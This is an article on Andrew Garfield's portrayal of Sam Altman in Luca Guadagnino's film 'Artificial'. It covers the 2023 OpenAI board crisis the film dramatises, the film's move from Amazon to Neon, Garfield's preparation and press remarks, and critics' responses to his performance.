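# Andrew Garfield as Sam Altman in "Artificial": the performance and the Oscar race

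## The film, the events it dramatises and its route to cinemas

"Artificial" is Luca Guadagnino's 2026 comedy-drama about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, played by Andrew Garfield. The story builds to November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then agreed within five days to take him back. The film had its world premiere at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026 and, as of early December, is due to open in American cinemas on Christmas Day.

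### Altman, OpenAI and the 2023 board crisis

Altman, born in Chicago in 1985, left Stanford University after two years and co-founded Loopt, a location-sharing app for phones. He later ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups. In December 2015 he founded OpenAI with Elon Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever, the engineer Greg Brockman and several others, and he became its chief executive in 2019. OpenAI builds large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write, answer questions and produce code. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became widely known within months.

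OpenAI had started as a non-profit laboratory, and in 2023 a non-profit board still controlled the business that had grown up underneath it. The directors' duty was to the organisation's mission of benefiting humanity. Investors had no vote, including Microsoft, which had put in the most money. That is how a handful of people could dismiss the best-known executive in the industry without asking anyone who had paid for it. The 2023 board crisis ran as follows, in San Francisco time:

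- **Friday 17 November.** Four of the six directors, Sutskever among them, fired Altman on a video call. Their public statement said that the board "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI". They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and took the board's chair away from Brockman, who resigned the same day. Jakub Pachocki and two other senior researchers also resigned.
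- **Saturday 18 November.** Investors and staff pressed the board to reverse its decision.
- **Sunday 19 November.** Altman went back to the office to negotiate, wearing a visitor's badge. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch. Around midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft.
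- **Monday 20 November.** More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing.
- **Tuesday 21 November.** Late in the evening, when it was already Wednesday in New York, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return under a new board. Of the directors who had fired him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on.

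The board gave little explanation at the time beyond saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Documents with more detail came out later.

### How much of this the film covers

Descriptions of the period the film covers differ by roughly twenty years. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed the first news of the project, describing a film about the attempted coup, with Garfield the leading contender to play Altman and no deals signed. A year later Young (2026), in *Amazon Dumps Luca Guadagnino's OpenAI Movie*, still described it as chronicling a "five-day period in 2023". Neon, the film's eventual distributor, at first suggested a similarly short period. In its press release, which appears in Celluloid Junkie's *Neon Secures Worldwide Rights to Luca Guadagnino's Highly Anticipated "Artificial"* (2026), Neon promised the "incredibly consequential days leading up to" the firing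 and reinstatement.

By the autumn the publicity had changed. The New York festival's announcement, in Awards Radar's *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Will Have Its World Premiere* (2026), refers to "two decades of machine learning research". A newer official synopsis, in The Movie Waffler's *New Trailer for Luca Guadagnino's ARTIFICIAL, Starring Andrew Garfield* (2026), refers to a "two decade artificial intelligence arms race".

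Cheshire (2026), who attended the premiere, outlines the plot in *NYFF 2026* and leaves little doubt that the film covers the longer span. It opens in Toronto in 2003, when the 17-year-old Sutskever walks into Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory. Hinton, who would later win a Nobel Prize, was working on artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples. Few of his colleagues expected much of them. Professor and student become partners, and their work takes them to Google. More than a decade into the story, Altman arrives with his friend Musk, recognises Sutskever's value and offers him a company that will help the human race and make its founders rich. OpenAI then grows, amid much youthful celebration, until the boardroom fight of 2023, which Cheshire calls the crux of the story. The London Film Festival's programme note (BFI, 2026) also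 describes both the rise of OpenAI and the period in which Altman lost his job, and gives a running time of 140 minutes.

The film covers about twenty years, and the five days are its climax. Early reports wrongly took them to be the whole story. Because the film starts with Sutskever, Garfield's Altman does not appear until the story is well under way.

Yura Borisov, an Oscar nominee for "Anora", plays Sutskever. Monica Barbaro, a nominee for "A Complete Unknown", is Murati, and Mark Rylance, who won for "Bridge of Spies", is Hinton. Ike Barinholtz plays Musk and Cooper Hoffman plays Brockman. Jason Schwartzman, Chris O'Dowd, Cooper Koch, Billie Lourd and Zosia Mamet have smaller parts.

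Guadagnino is the Italian director of "Call Me by Your Name" and "Challengers", and technology companies are a new subject for him. His screenwriter, Simon Rich, is a comedy writer who worked on the television sketch show "Saturday Night Live". According to Cremona (2026), in *OpenAI CEO biopic Artificial from Challengers director*, Rich's one earlier feature credit was the 2020 comedy "An American Pickle". Rich told the New York audience that he had worried about AI ever since a childhood friend warned him of its dangers. Guadagnino and Rich also produced the film, with David Heyman, Jeffrey Clifford and Jennifer Fox, and shot it in San Francisco and Italy between July and October 2025. Damon Albarn, the singer of Blur, wrote the score and some original songs.

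### Amazon drops the film

Amazon MGM Studios, Amazon's film arm, developed "Artificial" and meant to release it. In May 2026 it still planned to, but Ruimy (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Delayed to 2027*, relayed a Page Six Hollywood report that the studio had moved the film from the autumn to early 2027. Amazon did not want it to compete with Aaron Sorkin's sequel to "The Social Network", a similar film due in October.

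Then, on Friday 19 June, Amazon dropped the film altogether. It was nearly finished, had cost $40 million and had reportedly had some test screenings. In a statement that TheWrap's *Amazon MGM Drops Luca Guadagnino's Nearly Completed Sam Altman Movie* carried in full, the spokesperson praised Guadagnino and said that the film would be "better served if it were released by a different studio". This explains little, because the spokesperson did not say what another studio could do for the film that Amazon could not. Screen Daily cited reports that Mike Hopkins, the head of Prime Video and Amazon MGM Studios, made the decision. The decision reportedly shocked Guadagnino, whom the studio had supported until then.

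Suspicion fell at once on Amazon's other dealings with OpenAI. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI (2026) had announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it, $15 billion at first and another $35 billion in the following months "when certain conditions are met". In the same agreement, OpenAI committed to using large amounts of Amazon's computing capacity. Accounts differ on how long after the investment Amazon withdrew from the film. TheWrap reported four months and Screen Daily "several months", while another version has Amazon acting only days after signing. Amazon withdrew on 19 June, a little under four months after the announcement.

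According to TheWrap, Amazon denied that the film's subject and tone, including a reportedly caustic portrayal of Altman, had anything to do with the withdrawal. Other reports, which Cremona mentions without endorsing, suggested that the unflattering portrayal was the reason. The motive is easy to see, because Amazon had committed a great deal of money to Altman's company, and part of that money was still to come when the deal was announced. Amazon has not offered a better explanation, which makes its denial less convincing.

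A link between Amazon's investment in OpenAI and its decision to drop the film is plausible but unproven. The suspicion rests on motive and timing, and the timing is weaker evidence than it first appears. Amazon knew what the film was about when it approved it and, if the Page Six Hollywood report is correct, was still choosing a release date on ordinary commercial grounds more than two months after the OpenAI deal. That makes it less likely that the investment had already led Amazon to drop the film in February. But a senior executive could still have looked at the nearly finished film in June and decided, with the new partner in mind, that another company should release it.

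### Neon buys it

Guadagnino's agents at CAA Media Finance showed the film to possible buyers over the weekend after Amazon's announcement. *Neon in Talks to Rescue Luca Guadagnino's Sam Altman Biopic 'Artificial'* (Loving, 2026) reported that Netflix and Focus Features soon dropped out. For a time, the streaming company and distributor Mubi seemed a likely buyer. On 30 June, eleven days after the withdrawal, Neon announced that it had bought the worldwide rights.

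Neon is a small American distributor with an unusually good record at the Oscars, where its releases "Parasite" and "Anora" won Best Picture. It would not disclose what it paid for the film (Coyle, 2026, *OpenAI film 'Artificial,' dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon*). The People's Movies puts the price at around $20 million, half of what the film cost to make, but gives no source, so the figure deserves little weight.

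The change of owner mattered for Garfield mainly because it changed the release date. A film that first opens in early 2027 would ordinarily have to wait for the following year's Oscars. Neon brought the release back into 2026, said in its first announcement that "Artificial" would compete in this year's race, and has since mounted an awards campaign.

The New York festival showed the film on 5 October at Alice Tully Hall, with Guadagnino and members of the cast due to attend. The festival had hosted few world premieres until 2025, when the distributor A24 premiered "Marty Supreme" there and the film was later nominated for Best Picture. Cheshire reports that this success drew other distributors, and the 2026 festival had seven world premieres. London followed with a gala at the Royal Festival Hall on 11 October and further screenings on the 15th and 16th. The film opens in the United States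 on 25 December 2026. It opens in the UK and Ireland on 22 January 2027, according to Hibbs (2026) in *OpenAI CEO biopic Artificial from Luca Guadagnino confirms release date*.

### Garfield before "Artificial"

Sixteen years before playing Altman for Guadagnino, Garfield appeared in another film about a young technology founder, David Fincher's "The Social Network" (2010), written by Sorkin. He played Eduardo Saverin, who provides Facebook's first funding before his friend Mark Zuckerberg forces him out of the company. Fincher had first considered Garfield for Zuckerberg. According to Bautista (2026) in *Reviews*, the director decided that Garfield's "emotional access to his core humanity" made him wrong for that part and cast him as Saverin instead.

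Garfield's role as Saverin earned him supporting actor nominations at the Golden Globes and the BAFTAs, the British film awards, but not at the Oscars. The morning after the premiere of "Artificial", Ryan (2026) predicted in *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed* that the film would draw plenty of comparisons with "The Social Network", but found it closer in spirit to Martin Scorsese's "The Wolf of Wall Street".

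He had also just worked with Guadagnino on "After the Hunt" (2025), playing Hank Gibson, a popular Yale philosophy teacher whom a student accuses of sexual assault. The role was useful practice for playing Altman, because Gibson is charming and aggrieved, and the audience has to keep deciding how far to believe him.

Garfield has received two Oscar nominations, both for leading actor, but has not won. The first was for "Hacksaw Ridge" (2016), in which he played Desmond Doss, an army medic who refused to carry a weapon in the Second World War. The second was for "tick, tick... BOOM!" (2021), in which he played Jonathan Larson, the composer of the musical "Rent". Doss and Larson were real people, like Altman, but both had died before the films went into production, and both films portray them in a clearly admiring way.

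## How Garfield prepared the role and what he said about Altman

Garfield based his portrayal of Altman on documents, recorded footage and Simon Rich's script, and says he has never met him. Since August 2026 he has discussed Altman in magazines, on a podcast, on a talk show and at two festivals. Some of his remarks were about Altman himself, some about the people who run AI companies in general, and some only about the character in the film. Reporters have sometimes confused these, and have misreported whom a few of his sharpest remarks were about.

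### What he worked from

In an interview with the British edition of Esquire, Garfield listed his materials as the script, court transcripts, interviews and research. The Playlist's *Andrew Garfield, Who Plays Sam Altman In 'Artificial'* (2026) quotes the passage, in which he does not identify the court cases. Sutskever's deposition in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the best-known testimony about the 2023 board crisis. He gave it on 1 October 2025, when the shoot was nearly over, and it became public about a month later, so Garfield must have prepared from older transcripts.

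He also watched a great deal of Altman on video. At the New York premiere he spoke of two to three months of footage, according to Film-News.co.uk's *Artificial star Andrew Garfield tells what he really thinks about Sam Altman* (2026). He had not yet signed for the part in June 2025, and filming began in July, so he either started watching before he had a contract or, more likely, continued during the shoot. The A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield and Sam Altman can't agree on whether they've met* (2026) reports that the producers cast the film quickly and Guadagnino shot it in roughly two months because they wanted to keep up with events at OpenAI.

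Garfield also told Esquire that he had looked for Altman's traits in himself, including ones he was afraid of finding. He said there was something there for him to "integrate", by which he seems to mean admitting that an ugly quality is partly his own instead of assuming that only other people have it. The term comes from the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung, and Garfield uses similar language about other roles. *Andrew Garfield reveals why new film The Uprising gives him hope* (Kelly, 2026), in Radio Times, quotes him describing the outlaw as an "archetype" that comes up through "the cracks of the psyche". He also told Kelly that he mostly wants to be an actor who can disappear into the work. Looking for Altman's traits in himself suits that aim, because if he had decided in advance that Altman was nothing like him, his disapproval would probably have shown in the performance.

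Garfield went on to argue that people who refuse to see such qualities in themselves help to put men like Donald Trump and Nigel Farage in power. He then asked where in himself he might find a "wannabe fascist" and "grifter", among other insults. The Playlist introduced the passage as an account of looking for "elements of Altman", but Garfield did not call Altman a fascist. He had just named two politicians and was describing what he called "the bad part of us", though he may well have thought that playing Altman brought him closer to that part of himself.

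Guadagnino's only request in reports of the Esquire interview is "trust me", quoted in Film-News.co.uk's *'Cosy guy' Andrew Garfield relieved when filming Artificial was over* (2026). That was reasonable to ask of Garfield, since the two had just made "After the Hunt" together. But it is still unclear whether Guadagnino wanted a close impersonation of Altman or something looser, and how much he changed on set.

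Garfield's remarks, as relayed by Film-News.co.uk, The Playlist and The A.V. Club, do not cover voice coaching, movement lessons or make-up. However, The A.V. Club's *Unlike Jesse Eisenberg, Andrew Garfield isn't worried about being associated* (2026) mentions in passing that one of Altman's brothers approved of the walk Garfield uses in the film. A brother is a good judge of Altman's walk and has no reason to flatter the film, so Garfield evidently copied at least the walk with care, presumably from the months of footage.

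### The disputed wave

Altman has also praised the imitation, though it is not certain whom he saw. In an interview that Vanity Fair published in early October 2026, he recalled the crew filming outside his house. Walking to get coffee one morning, he saw a man with the same clothes and backpack as his, which he said felt like a glitch in a simulation. The two waved and went their separate ways. Altman found it strange to see someone who had "nailed your kind of quirky mannerisms".

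Garfield does not remember this. At the question-and-answer session after the New York premiere he said, "If that happened, I must have blacked out." He told GQ magazine, in an interview published on 4 November, that he had replayed Altman's account a few times to work out what Altman was saying. Garfield said the crew had heard that Altman was not at home, and that he thought he had seen one security guard. *Andrew Garfield Disputes Sam Altman's Story About Meeting on 'Artificial' Set* (Welch, 2026) quotes his suggestion that Altman "maybe mistook someone else for me". An OpenAI representative then told GQ that Altman had been at home and had waved. By 19 November Garfield was telling Vanity Fair that he had spent the day checking the windows of the house and every tinted car window, hoping for a glimpse of Altman, and said, "I wish I had."

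Altman's account conflicts with Garfield's, and neither has independent support. The OpenAI representative works for Altman and was unlikely to contradict him, while Garfield can say only that he noticed nobody. Garfield's suggestion of a mistake is plausible, because film crews often use stand-ins and doubles in the star's costume, and one of them might well pass for the star from across a street. In that case, Altman was really complimenting someone else, or based his compliment partly on the trailer, which had been out for weeks by then. Barbaro, who plays Murati, questioned whether Altman had been there at all and said that the story "feels textbook to me", which The A.V. Club took as a reference to his reputation for deceiving people. Her suspicion is unfair on this evidence, because people often misremember brief encounters and Altman had little to gain from inventing a friendly one.

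Even by Altman's account, he and Garfield only waved to each other and did not speak, and Garfield had already started playing the part, so the encounter would have taught him nothing. Garfield also did not contact Altman while preparing for the role, according to The News International's *Andrew Garfield talks about Sam Altman* (2026), which credits Reuters.

### August and September: damage, relief and nerves

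Reports of the Esquire interview appeared on 25 August, well before anyone outside the industry had seen the film. In the most widely repeated line, Garfield said that a person must have "a certain ability to dissociate" to take charge of a company or technology that they know will badly damage "the soul of humanity". Dissociating here means cutting oneself off from feelings or facts that would otherwise be hard to bear.

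The Playlist's headline attributed the damage to "OpenAI/Tech". Garfield had said "anyone", which makes it a remark about a kind of executive, but he had just been explaining that he did not know Altman, so he almost certainly had Altman in mind too. The Playlist printed the words "must have" in square brackets, which means an editor supplied them. Garfield clearly linked the job with dissociation, but the printed sentence may make the link sound firmer than he did.

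In the same interview, Garfield said of playing Altman, "Thank God that's over", which DeFrank (2026), in *Andrew Garfield Admits He Didn't Love Playing OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, put in the headline. He said he felt the same relief after playing Hank Gibson, the professor in "After the Hunt", because he prefers to be "community-minded" and a good friend. The Anglo-Celt's *Andrew Garfield 'fascinated' by psychology of OpenAI tech giant Sam Altman* (2026) adds that he was grateful for both parts, although he did not love playing them. He was describing what it is like to spend months as that sort of person. Since Gibson is fictional, the relief is better evidence about Garfield's tastes than about Altman or anyone else at OpenAI.

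On 2 September, the website BroBible published an interview with the phrase "Modern Emperor Who Feels Like He's the Right Leader For This Moment" in its headline. In *Andrew Garfield On Playing Sam Altman*, Italiano (2026) was asking about the contrast between "Artificial" and "The Uprising", Paul Greengrass's film about the English Peasants' Revolt of 1381. Garfield made that film straight after "Artificial" and plays a ploughman who leads the rebels. BroBible presented the phrase as a comparison between Altman and an emperor, but it could equally describe the character. An actor working from a script decides what the man "feels" about his own fitness to lead, and the contrast with a medieval rebel encourages a grand comparison.

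Garfield was more nervous on "SmartLess", the podcast hosted by Jason Bateman, Sean Hayes and Will Arnett. PinkNews' *Andrew Garfield 'really scared' of backlash to playing Sam Altman* (2026) reported on 8 September that he was "really scared" about the film. When the hosts asked whether he meant a backlash, he agreed, saying that Altman is arguably one of the most powerful people on the planet. He seems to have been worried more about Altman himself than about reviewers or the public. According to PinkNews' *First look at Andrew Garfield as OpenAI billionaire Sam Altman in Artificial* (2026), he then joked that Altman had probably hacked his phone. He also quickly qualified his statement that he had played Altman, adding "or an interpretation of this person".

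Garfield also gave his most candid account of what he did not know on "SmartLess". He said of Altman that he knew nothing about "the interior of his soul" and had to interpret what he had understood, seen and read, along with what the script and his imagination gave him. The list that The Playlist quoted from Esquire left out imagination, which belongs there because much of the story happens in rooms where nobody was filming.

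Later that month he told the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel that he had stopped using ChatGPT after playing Altman, just as he had left Facebook after "The Social Network", according to ThePrint's *Andrew Garfield quits ChatGPT after playing OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026). This is a judgement on the product or on his own habits, and it has the merit of involving a small sacrifice. But since he did the same thing sixteen years earlier, it may be partly what he does after making films about technology companies.

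### October: New York and London

Kelly's interview went online on 5 October, the day of the New York premiere. It had already run in the printed Radio Times, so Garfield must have given it earlier. Asked how he felt about AI after making the film, he said he was "very curious and healthily afraid". He called it a "civic duty" to question who the people shaping the technology are. He did not accuse any of them of anything, and he referred to Altman only as "one of our tech figureheads" whose psyche had been fascinating to enter.

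He also admitted to nerves about playing living people, telling Kelly that it was a strange choice but an exciting one. He had already played two, Eduardo Saverin in "The Social Network" and the television preacher Jim Bakker in "The Eyes of Tammy Faye" (2021). Unlike Altman, neither man was running one of the most powerful companies in the world at the time, which may be why Garfield sounded more frightened on "SmartLess" than he did with Kelly.

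At the premiere, Garfield called the portrayal a "heavy responsibility", expressed compassion for Altman and said that his view of him had changed during the work. He also talked about how charming Altman can be, referring to his appearance before Congress, which Garfield had presumably watched among all that footage. Film-News.co.uk's summary broadened this to "the influence and charm of tech leaders", which could be read as a warning about the whole industry. In August, The Playlist did the reverse and presented a remark about executives in general as one about OpenAI.

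Garfield's remark about Congress is more useful than most of what he said that autumn because other people can check it. Anyone can watch Altman talk to legislators and judge whether he is charming, though not necessarily whether the charm is sincere.

In an interview with The Hollywood Reporter at about the time of the premiere, Garfield also reportedly wondered how such a leader sleeps at night. The question is close to his August remark about dissociation, in which he explained more confidently how people live with that kind of responsibility.

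The London Film Festival screened the film on 11 October. Geo News' *Andrew Garfield reacts to Oscar buzz for 'Artificial'* (2026) noted that when the Oscars came up on the red carpet, Garfield told Variety he was flattered anyone would see the film. He also made his warmest remarks there about the people who run AI companies. He said he had taken the part out of "pure curiosity and fear" and a wish to understand the people who are "ushering us into this next phase of the world", but he did not present the fear as a feeling about Altman personally. He said the people at the top of these companies must have "courage and imagination and resilience" to withstand so much criticism and such close attention. He thought the attention was right, because the public needs to know who is in power.

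Garfield, who is 43, said that he did not know Altman, who is 41, and had a lot of compassion for somebody of nearly his own age who has to live with a film about himself. He said of the character, "It's not him, but it's an idea of what this story is". Altman had likewise told Vanity Fair that he was not expecting an "accurate depiction".

In November, GQ asked Garfield whether people would go on associating him with Altman. Jesse Eisenberg has spent years trying to shake off Mark Zuckerberg, whom he played in "The Social Network", but Garfield said he was not concerned about the same thing happening to him, and that his obituary would begin with "Erstwhile Spider-Man" anyway. The fear he had described on "SmartLess" was about how a powerful man might react, not about his career. He also had less reason for that fear by November, because a month had passed since the premiere and Altman's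 public response had consisted largely of a story about a friendly wave.

### Whether August and October agree

Garfield's tone changed between August and October. In Esquire in August, he pictured people who know their technology will do great harm and manage not to feel it. In London in October, he credited people in the same position with courage. A reader who saw only those two quotations would assume that he had changed his mind or that someone had spoken to him about his remarks.

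Garfield's two remarks fit together. Both are about executives as a class, and in both he reasons from the job to the sort of person who could stand it. He may be describing the same trait twice. Someone who can read attacks on himself every morning and carry on has learned to detach himself, and the same habit would help him ignore the consequences of his work. It looks like resilience when he is shutting out abuse, but dissociation is a fair name for it when he is shutting out harm to other people.

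In his Esquire remark, Garfield took for granted that the technology will damage humanity and that its makers know this. By October he sounded less certain. He was "afraid" and "curious", which are feelings about an outcome that is still open. He did not take the earlier statement back, and his call for the public to question these people would make little sense if he had stopped worrying. But in London he did not repeat the charge that they know it will do damage, which is much more serious than saying we should find out who they are.

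The occasion probably explains most of the difference between what Garfield told Esquire and what he said on the red carpet. His research for the role doesn't explain it, because he finished playing Altman in the autumn of 2025 and had learned whatever he learned from the part long before he spoke to Esquire. The long magazine profile gave him room to discuss fascism and the human soul. On the red carpet he had about a minute and a film to promote, and Altman had just started giving interviews about it. Garfield's compassion may also be genuine, since it is easier to feel sorry for someone when two thousand people are about to watch a film about him.

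### What he is in a position to know

Garfield is probably a better witness than most to Altman's public manner. Few people have had reason to watch Altman for months, noting how he stands, where he pauses and how he responds to hostile questions. Not meeting him was no great handicap for this purpose, because Altman would surely have adjusted his behavior knowing that he was talking to the actor about to play him.

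Garfield's knowledge of Altman is limited to what the recordings show. For the private scenes he had Rich's script, perhaps some testimony, and his own imagination. If playing those scenes left him with the impression of a lonely man or a ruthless one, he got that impression largely from Rich. He can therefore speak with authority about the character, but his remarks carry very little when a headline applies them to Altman himself. The same caution applies to the change of view he described in New York, because he was reading Rich's version of Altman the whole time he was watching the real one.

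Garfield's general claims about AI executives have a different weakness. He prepared to play one of them, Altman, and nothing in his account suggests that he studied the heads of other AI companies nearly as carefully. His claim about "anyone who takes on that level of responsibility" is therefore based on what he learned about Altman and a guess about the others.

An actor has to make a person's behaviour make sense from the inside, and may notice things that a journalist would miss. But this produces only a possible set of motives for Altman's public behaviour, and others would explain it just as well. A sincere idealist and a skilled manipulator could give a senator the same answer with the same modest smile, and even after months of footage Garfield would not know which of them he was watching.

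## What Garfield does on screen and how critics judged it

Garfield plays Altman as a man who works out what each person wants to hear and then says it. The audience can see this long before Ilya Sutskever can, and by the time Sutskever turns on him, Altman has the support of the rest of the company. Critics at the New York and London festivals mostly admired the performance, including one who disliked the film. They disagreed about whether this Altman is a believable person or a cartoon, and about whether Yura Borisov, who plays Sutskever, is better than Garfield.

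### The walk, the squint and the smile

Two critics who reviewed the film from London praised the way Garfield walks as Altman. Wales (2026), in *Artificial LFF review* for the site Miss Flicks, pointed out that Garfield does not look much like Altman but thought he had captured his walk and mannerisms. Gohil (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’ Is a Sharp, Darkly Comic Drama (LFF)* for Nexus Point News, praised his expressions and the way he speaks but found the walk perhaps most impressive. Gohil thought Garfield almost disappears into the role.

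Guadagnino and his cinematographer, Malik Hassan Sayeed, often let so much California sun into the frame that the characters squint or shield their eyes, Altman most of all. Monica Castillo, in The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins*, takes the glare as an attempt to throw light on backroom deals. The squinting may also make Altman harder to read.

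Bautista writes that even when you know Altman is manipulating everyone, Garfield's smile makes you believe him, just as Sutskever does. Olga Artemyeva, in ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026), describes a charm that is superficial but so natural that "you can't help but wish for him to love you". Gohil also feels the charm but does not trust it, and finds Altman harder to understand as the film goes on.

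Garfield also touches people often. Critics mention a caress and an embrace, and Adams (2026), who reviewed the New York premiere for Pajiba in *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Spills the Guts of Tech-Creep Sam Altman's OpenAI*, noticed "repressed neck-grabs" among the company's young men. Adams says that Altman being gay is the film's only hint of sexuality, and that even this feels like snuggling. Gohil likewise found the film much less sensual than Guadagnino's usual work. On their accounts, Altman's touch is mostly friendly, which makes it more useful to him because employees are unlikely to object.

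### Three scenes

Altman wants to hire Sutskever away from Google, where Sutskever feels undervalued and a senior executive played by Chris O'Dowd cannot see how the company would make money from AI. Bautista describes Garfield gently caressing Borisov's hand over dinner and whispering his admiration for Sutskever's vision, and compares him to the snake in the Garden of Eden.

Altman has noticed that Sutskever is desperate for someone to listen. Money alone would probably not have won Sutskever over, since Google had more of it than anyone. Garfield does not show whether Altman means the compliment. Castillo also describes a close-up of Garfield's hand as Altman embraces Sutskever and welcomes him into the new venture, so Guadagnino evidently wants the audience to watch Garfield's hands.

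Altman next needs people to believe that a tiny laboratory can build something enormous. On a hike, he explains that the Golden Gate Bridge became possible only when engineers learned to make cables long enough, and that OpenAI will make the cables for the future. His listener is probably Sutskever, since Castillo calls Altman a "hiker and hypeman" in her account of how he courts Sutskever.

The speech is almost empty as an argument, because it amounts to saying that a hard thing becomes possible once somebody solves the hard part. But it would appeal to a scientist who believes he is the person to solve it. It also makes Sutskever's life's work one part of something larger, which Altman gets to describe. The viewer learns that Altman contributes the story to the partnership and depends on other people for the technology.

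As OpenAI grows, Sutskever worries about what it is making. At a company retreat he burns an effigy, hoping to turn his colleagues towards AI that helps humanity. They drown him out with chants of "Feel the AGI". AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do most intellectual work as well as a person. According to Adams, Altman gets the whole company chanting, at campfires and beer parties, while "manipulating everyone into a cult of exactly one".

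Altman wants his staff's devotion and gets it by making the work feel like a party. At dinner he had given Sutskever the attention that nobody else would. Now everyone in the company is focused on Altman, so he doesn't have to argue with Sutskever about safety. A viewer who remembers the dinner can see how badly Sutskever has misjudged their bargain.

### How Altman changes as he gains power

For much of the film, Altman adapts to whoever he is with. He microwaves pizza with young programmers in a shared house. After Musk leaves and OpenAI needs another rich backer, he chats about cricket with Microsoft's Satya Nadella in an expensive restaurant. When Musk leaves, and later Dario Amodei, the researcher who went on to found the rival company Anthropic, Altman describes it as letting everyone do what they are most comfortable with. Describing a rejection this way makes him sound generous and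 ends the discussion.

Bautista says this façade drops whenever Altman has leverage. Wales saw a slower change, from a friendly, approachable man to one whom others accuse of lying, manipulating people and stirring up division to stay in charge. The change matters most at the climax, when Altman confronts Sutskever and the rest of the board. Cheshire, who calls Altman "a gifted leader and a quasi-sociopath", writes that his personal power matters more and more as the story approaches this scene.

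One critic saw no such change. *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times* (Yorke 2026), a PopMatters review from the London festival, describes Altman as the only one of the film's many grifters who is consistent in his manner, because "he never feigns benevolence". This is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. Altman whispers admiration over dinner and offers a scientist the chance to benefit the whole human race, and unless he means it, he is surely feigning something.

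Yorke may still be partly right, since Altman wants the same thing at the end as at the beginning and never seems embarrassed about it. Gohil was struck by how confident Altman remains in his own position even when the company's future is uncertain. If all five critics' accounts are accurate, Garfield probably plays a man whose ambition stays constant but who tries less to be liked as he needs people less.

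Garfield withholds the reason for Altman's ambition, and Bautista says that viewers never get to understand it. This suits a story that the audience mostly follows alongside Sutskever, who does not understand Altman's motives either. It also leaves a central part of the film unexplained, which bothered some critics more than it bothered Bautista.

### Comedy and menace

Neon's advertising has heavily emphasized the menace, making the film look like a thriller. In the teaser, which came out on 8 September and lasts a little over a minute, Altman arrives at an isolated compound while other people explain the stakes in voiceover. The A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield plots the fall of countries in the Artificial teaser* compares his sleek car to the Batmobile. The synopsis released with the full trailer on 19 November, printed in Flickering Myth's *Andrew Garfield is OpenAI’s Sam Altman in trailer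 for Luca Guadagnino’s Artificial*, describes a battle over technology that could change the fate of humanity.

Critics describe a much sillier film. Someone plays a video game in his underpants, and people party in slow motion in theirs. Adams thought the film, with its hoodies and baggy shorts, resembled a 2000s teen comedy, particularly "Superbad". He found Garfield "serpentine, hilarious and horrific in equal measure". Gohil laughed at the petty arguments, then felt uneasy about laughing because the characters are making decisions that could affect millions.

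Cheshire pictures the acting as a semicircle, with Borisov's focused, realistic Sutskever at one end and Ike Barinholtz's Musk, "so broad it almost doesn't work", at the other. Garfield is between them and borrows from both. This probably helps make Altman a plausible persuader, because he seems sane next to Musk and worldly next to Sutskever.

The balance is also hard to keep. Too much comedy would make Altman one more rich fool, but with too little, the party scenes would make no sense. The Guardian's reviewer thought the film as a whole had not managed it, and called the film a "tonal jumble" with some chilling elements. Adams admired the same mixture. Both critics were describing more than Garfield's performance, but an unsteady tone could hurt him more than Borisov, who can play nearly everything straight.

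### Premiere-night reactions

The earliest praise came in posts on X after the New York screening on 5 October. *'Artificial' Reviews Are In* (Stern, 2026), on the celebrity news site Just Jared, collected several of them. Clayton Davis of Variety called the film Guadagnino's best in a decade and praised both Garfield and Borisov. Joshua Rothkopf of the Los Angeles Times called the film the "spiritual sequel" to "The Social Network". Matt Neglia of Next Best Picture found it entertaining and frightening. *Andrew Garfield pode finalmente vencer o Oscar com filme sobre a IA* (Cierro, 2026), on the Brazilian site Tangerina, reports that Neglia also considered Garfield's performance one of the most disturbing and transformative of his career.

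These posts show that the premiere went well, but they deserve less weight than the reviews. Their writers had just left a gala and had room for only a sentence or two. Davis and Neglia are also awards writers, who are quick to notice an actor's transformation because voters often reward one. None of the three posts, as Stern and Cierro relay them, describes what Garfield does in any scene.

### Reviews from New York

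The first full reviews followed within hours. In *NYFF Film Review*, for Awards Radar, Magidson (2026) found the film funny and terrifying, and blamed irresponsibility for a possible AI disaster. Ryan, who had compared the film to "The Wolf of Wall Street", explained that both are about a "dirtbag party boy", but the one in "Artificial" is in charge of the future of humanity. TheWrap's reviewer called it a "sensual, terrifying audit" of an apocalypse already under way. Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, published by Time on 7 October, found the film both despairing and exhilarating.

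Nicolas Rapold gave the film four stars out of five in the Financial Times. Rotten Tomatoes' *Artificial (2026)* quotes his view that the "strange potency of its lead performances" helps make it compulsive viewing, which is praise for Borisov as well as Garfield. "Strange" also fits what other critics describe, because both men play people who are odd to be around, in different ways.

Several reviewers were cooler. The Guardian gave the film three stars out of five and found it muddled. Consequence gave it a B and complained that it lacked subtlety. Castillo, in The A.V. Club, also gave it a B but wrote about it warmly. Screen International's reviewer called the film "surprisingly toothless" and said the screenplay offers no real insight into the people who make the technology, though the review's headline said Garfield impresses as Altman.

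Artemyeva was the least impressed. In her ScreenAnarchy review she says that Guadagnino and Rich ignore their characters, make clever people stupid so that the message is clear, and pile on style until it overwhelms the story. She exempts Garfield, writing that he turns an obscure figure in the script into a convincing human being and that his performance "somewhat glues the film together". Her praise is perhaps the best evidence in his favour from New York, because it comes from a critic who disliked the film.

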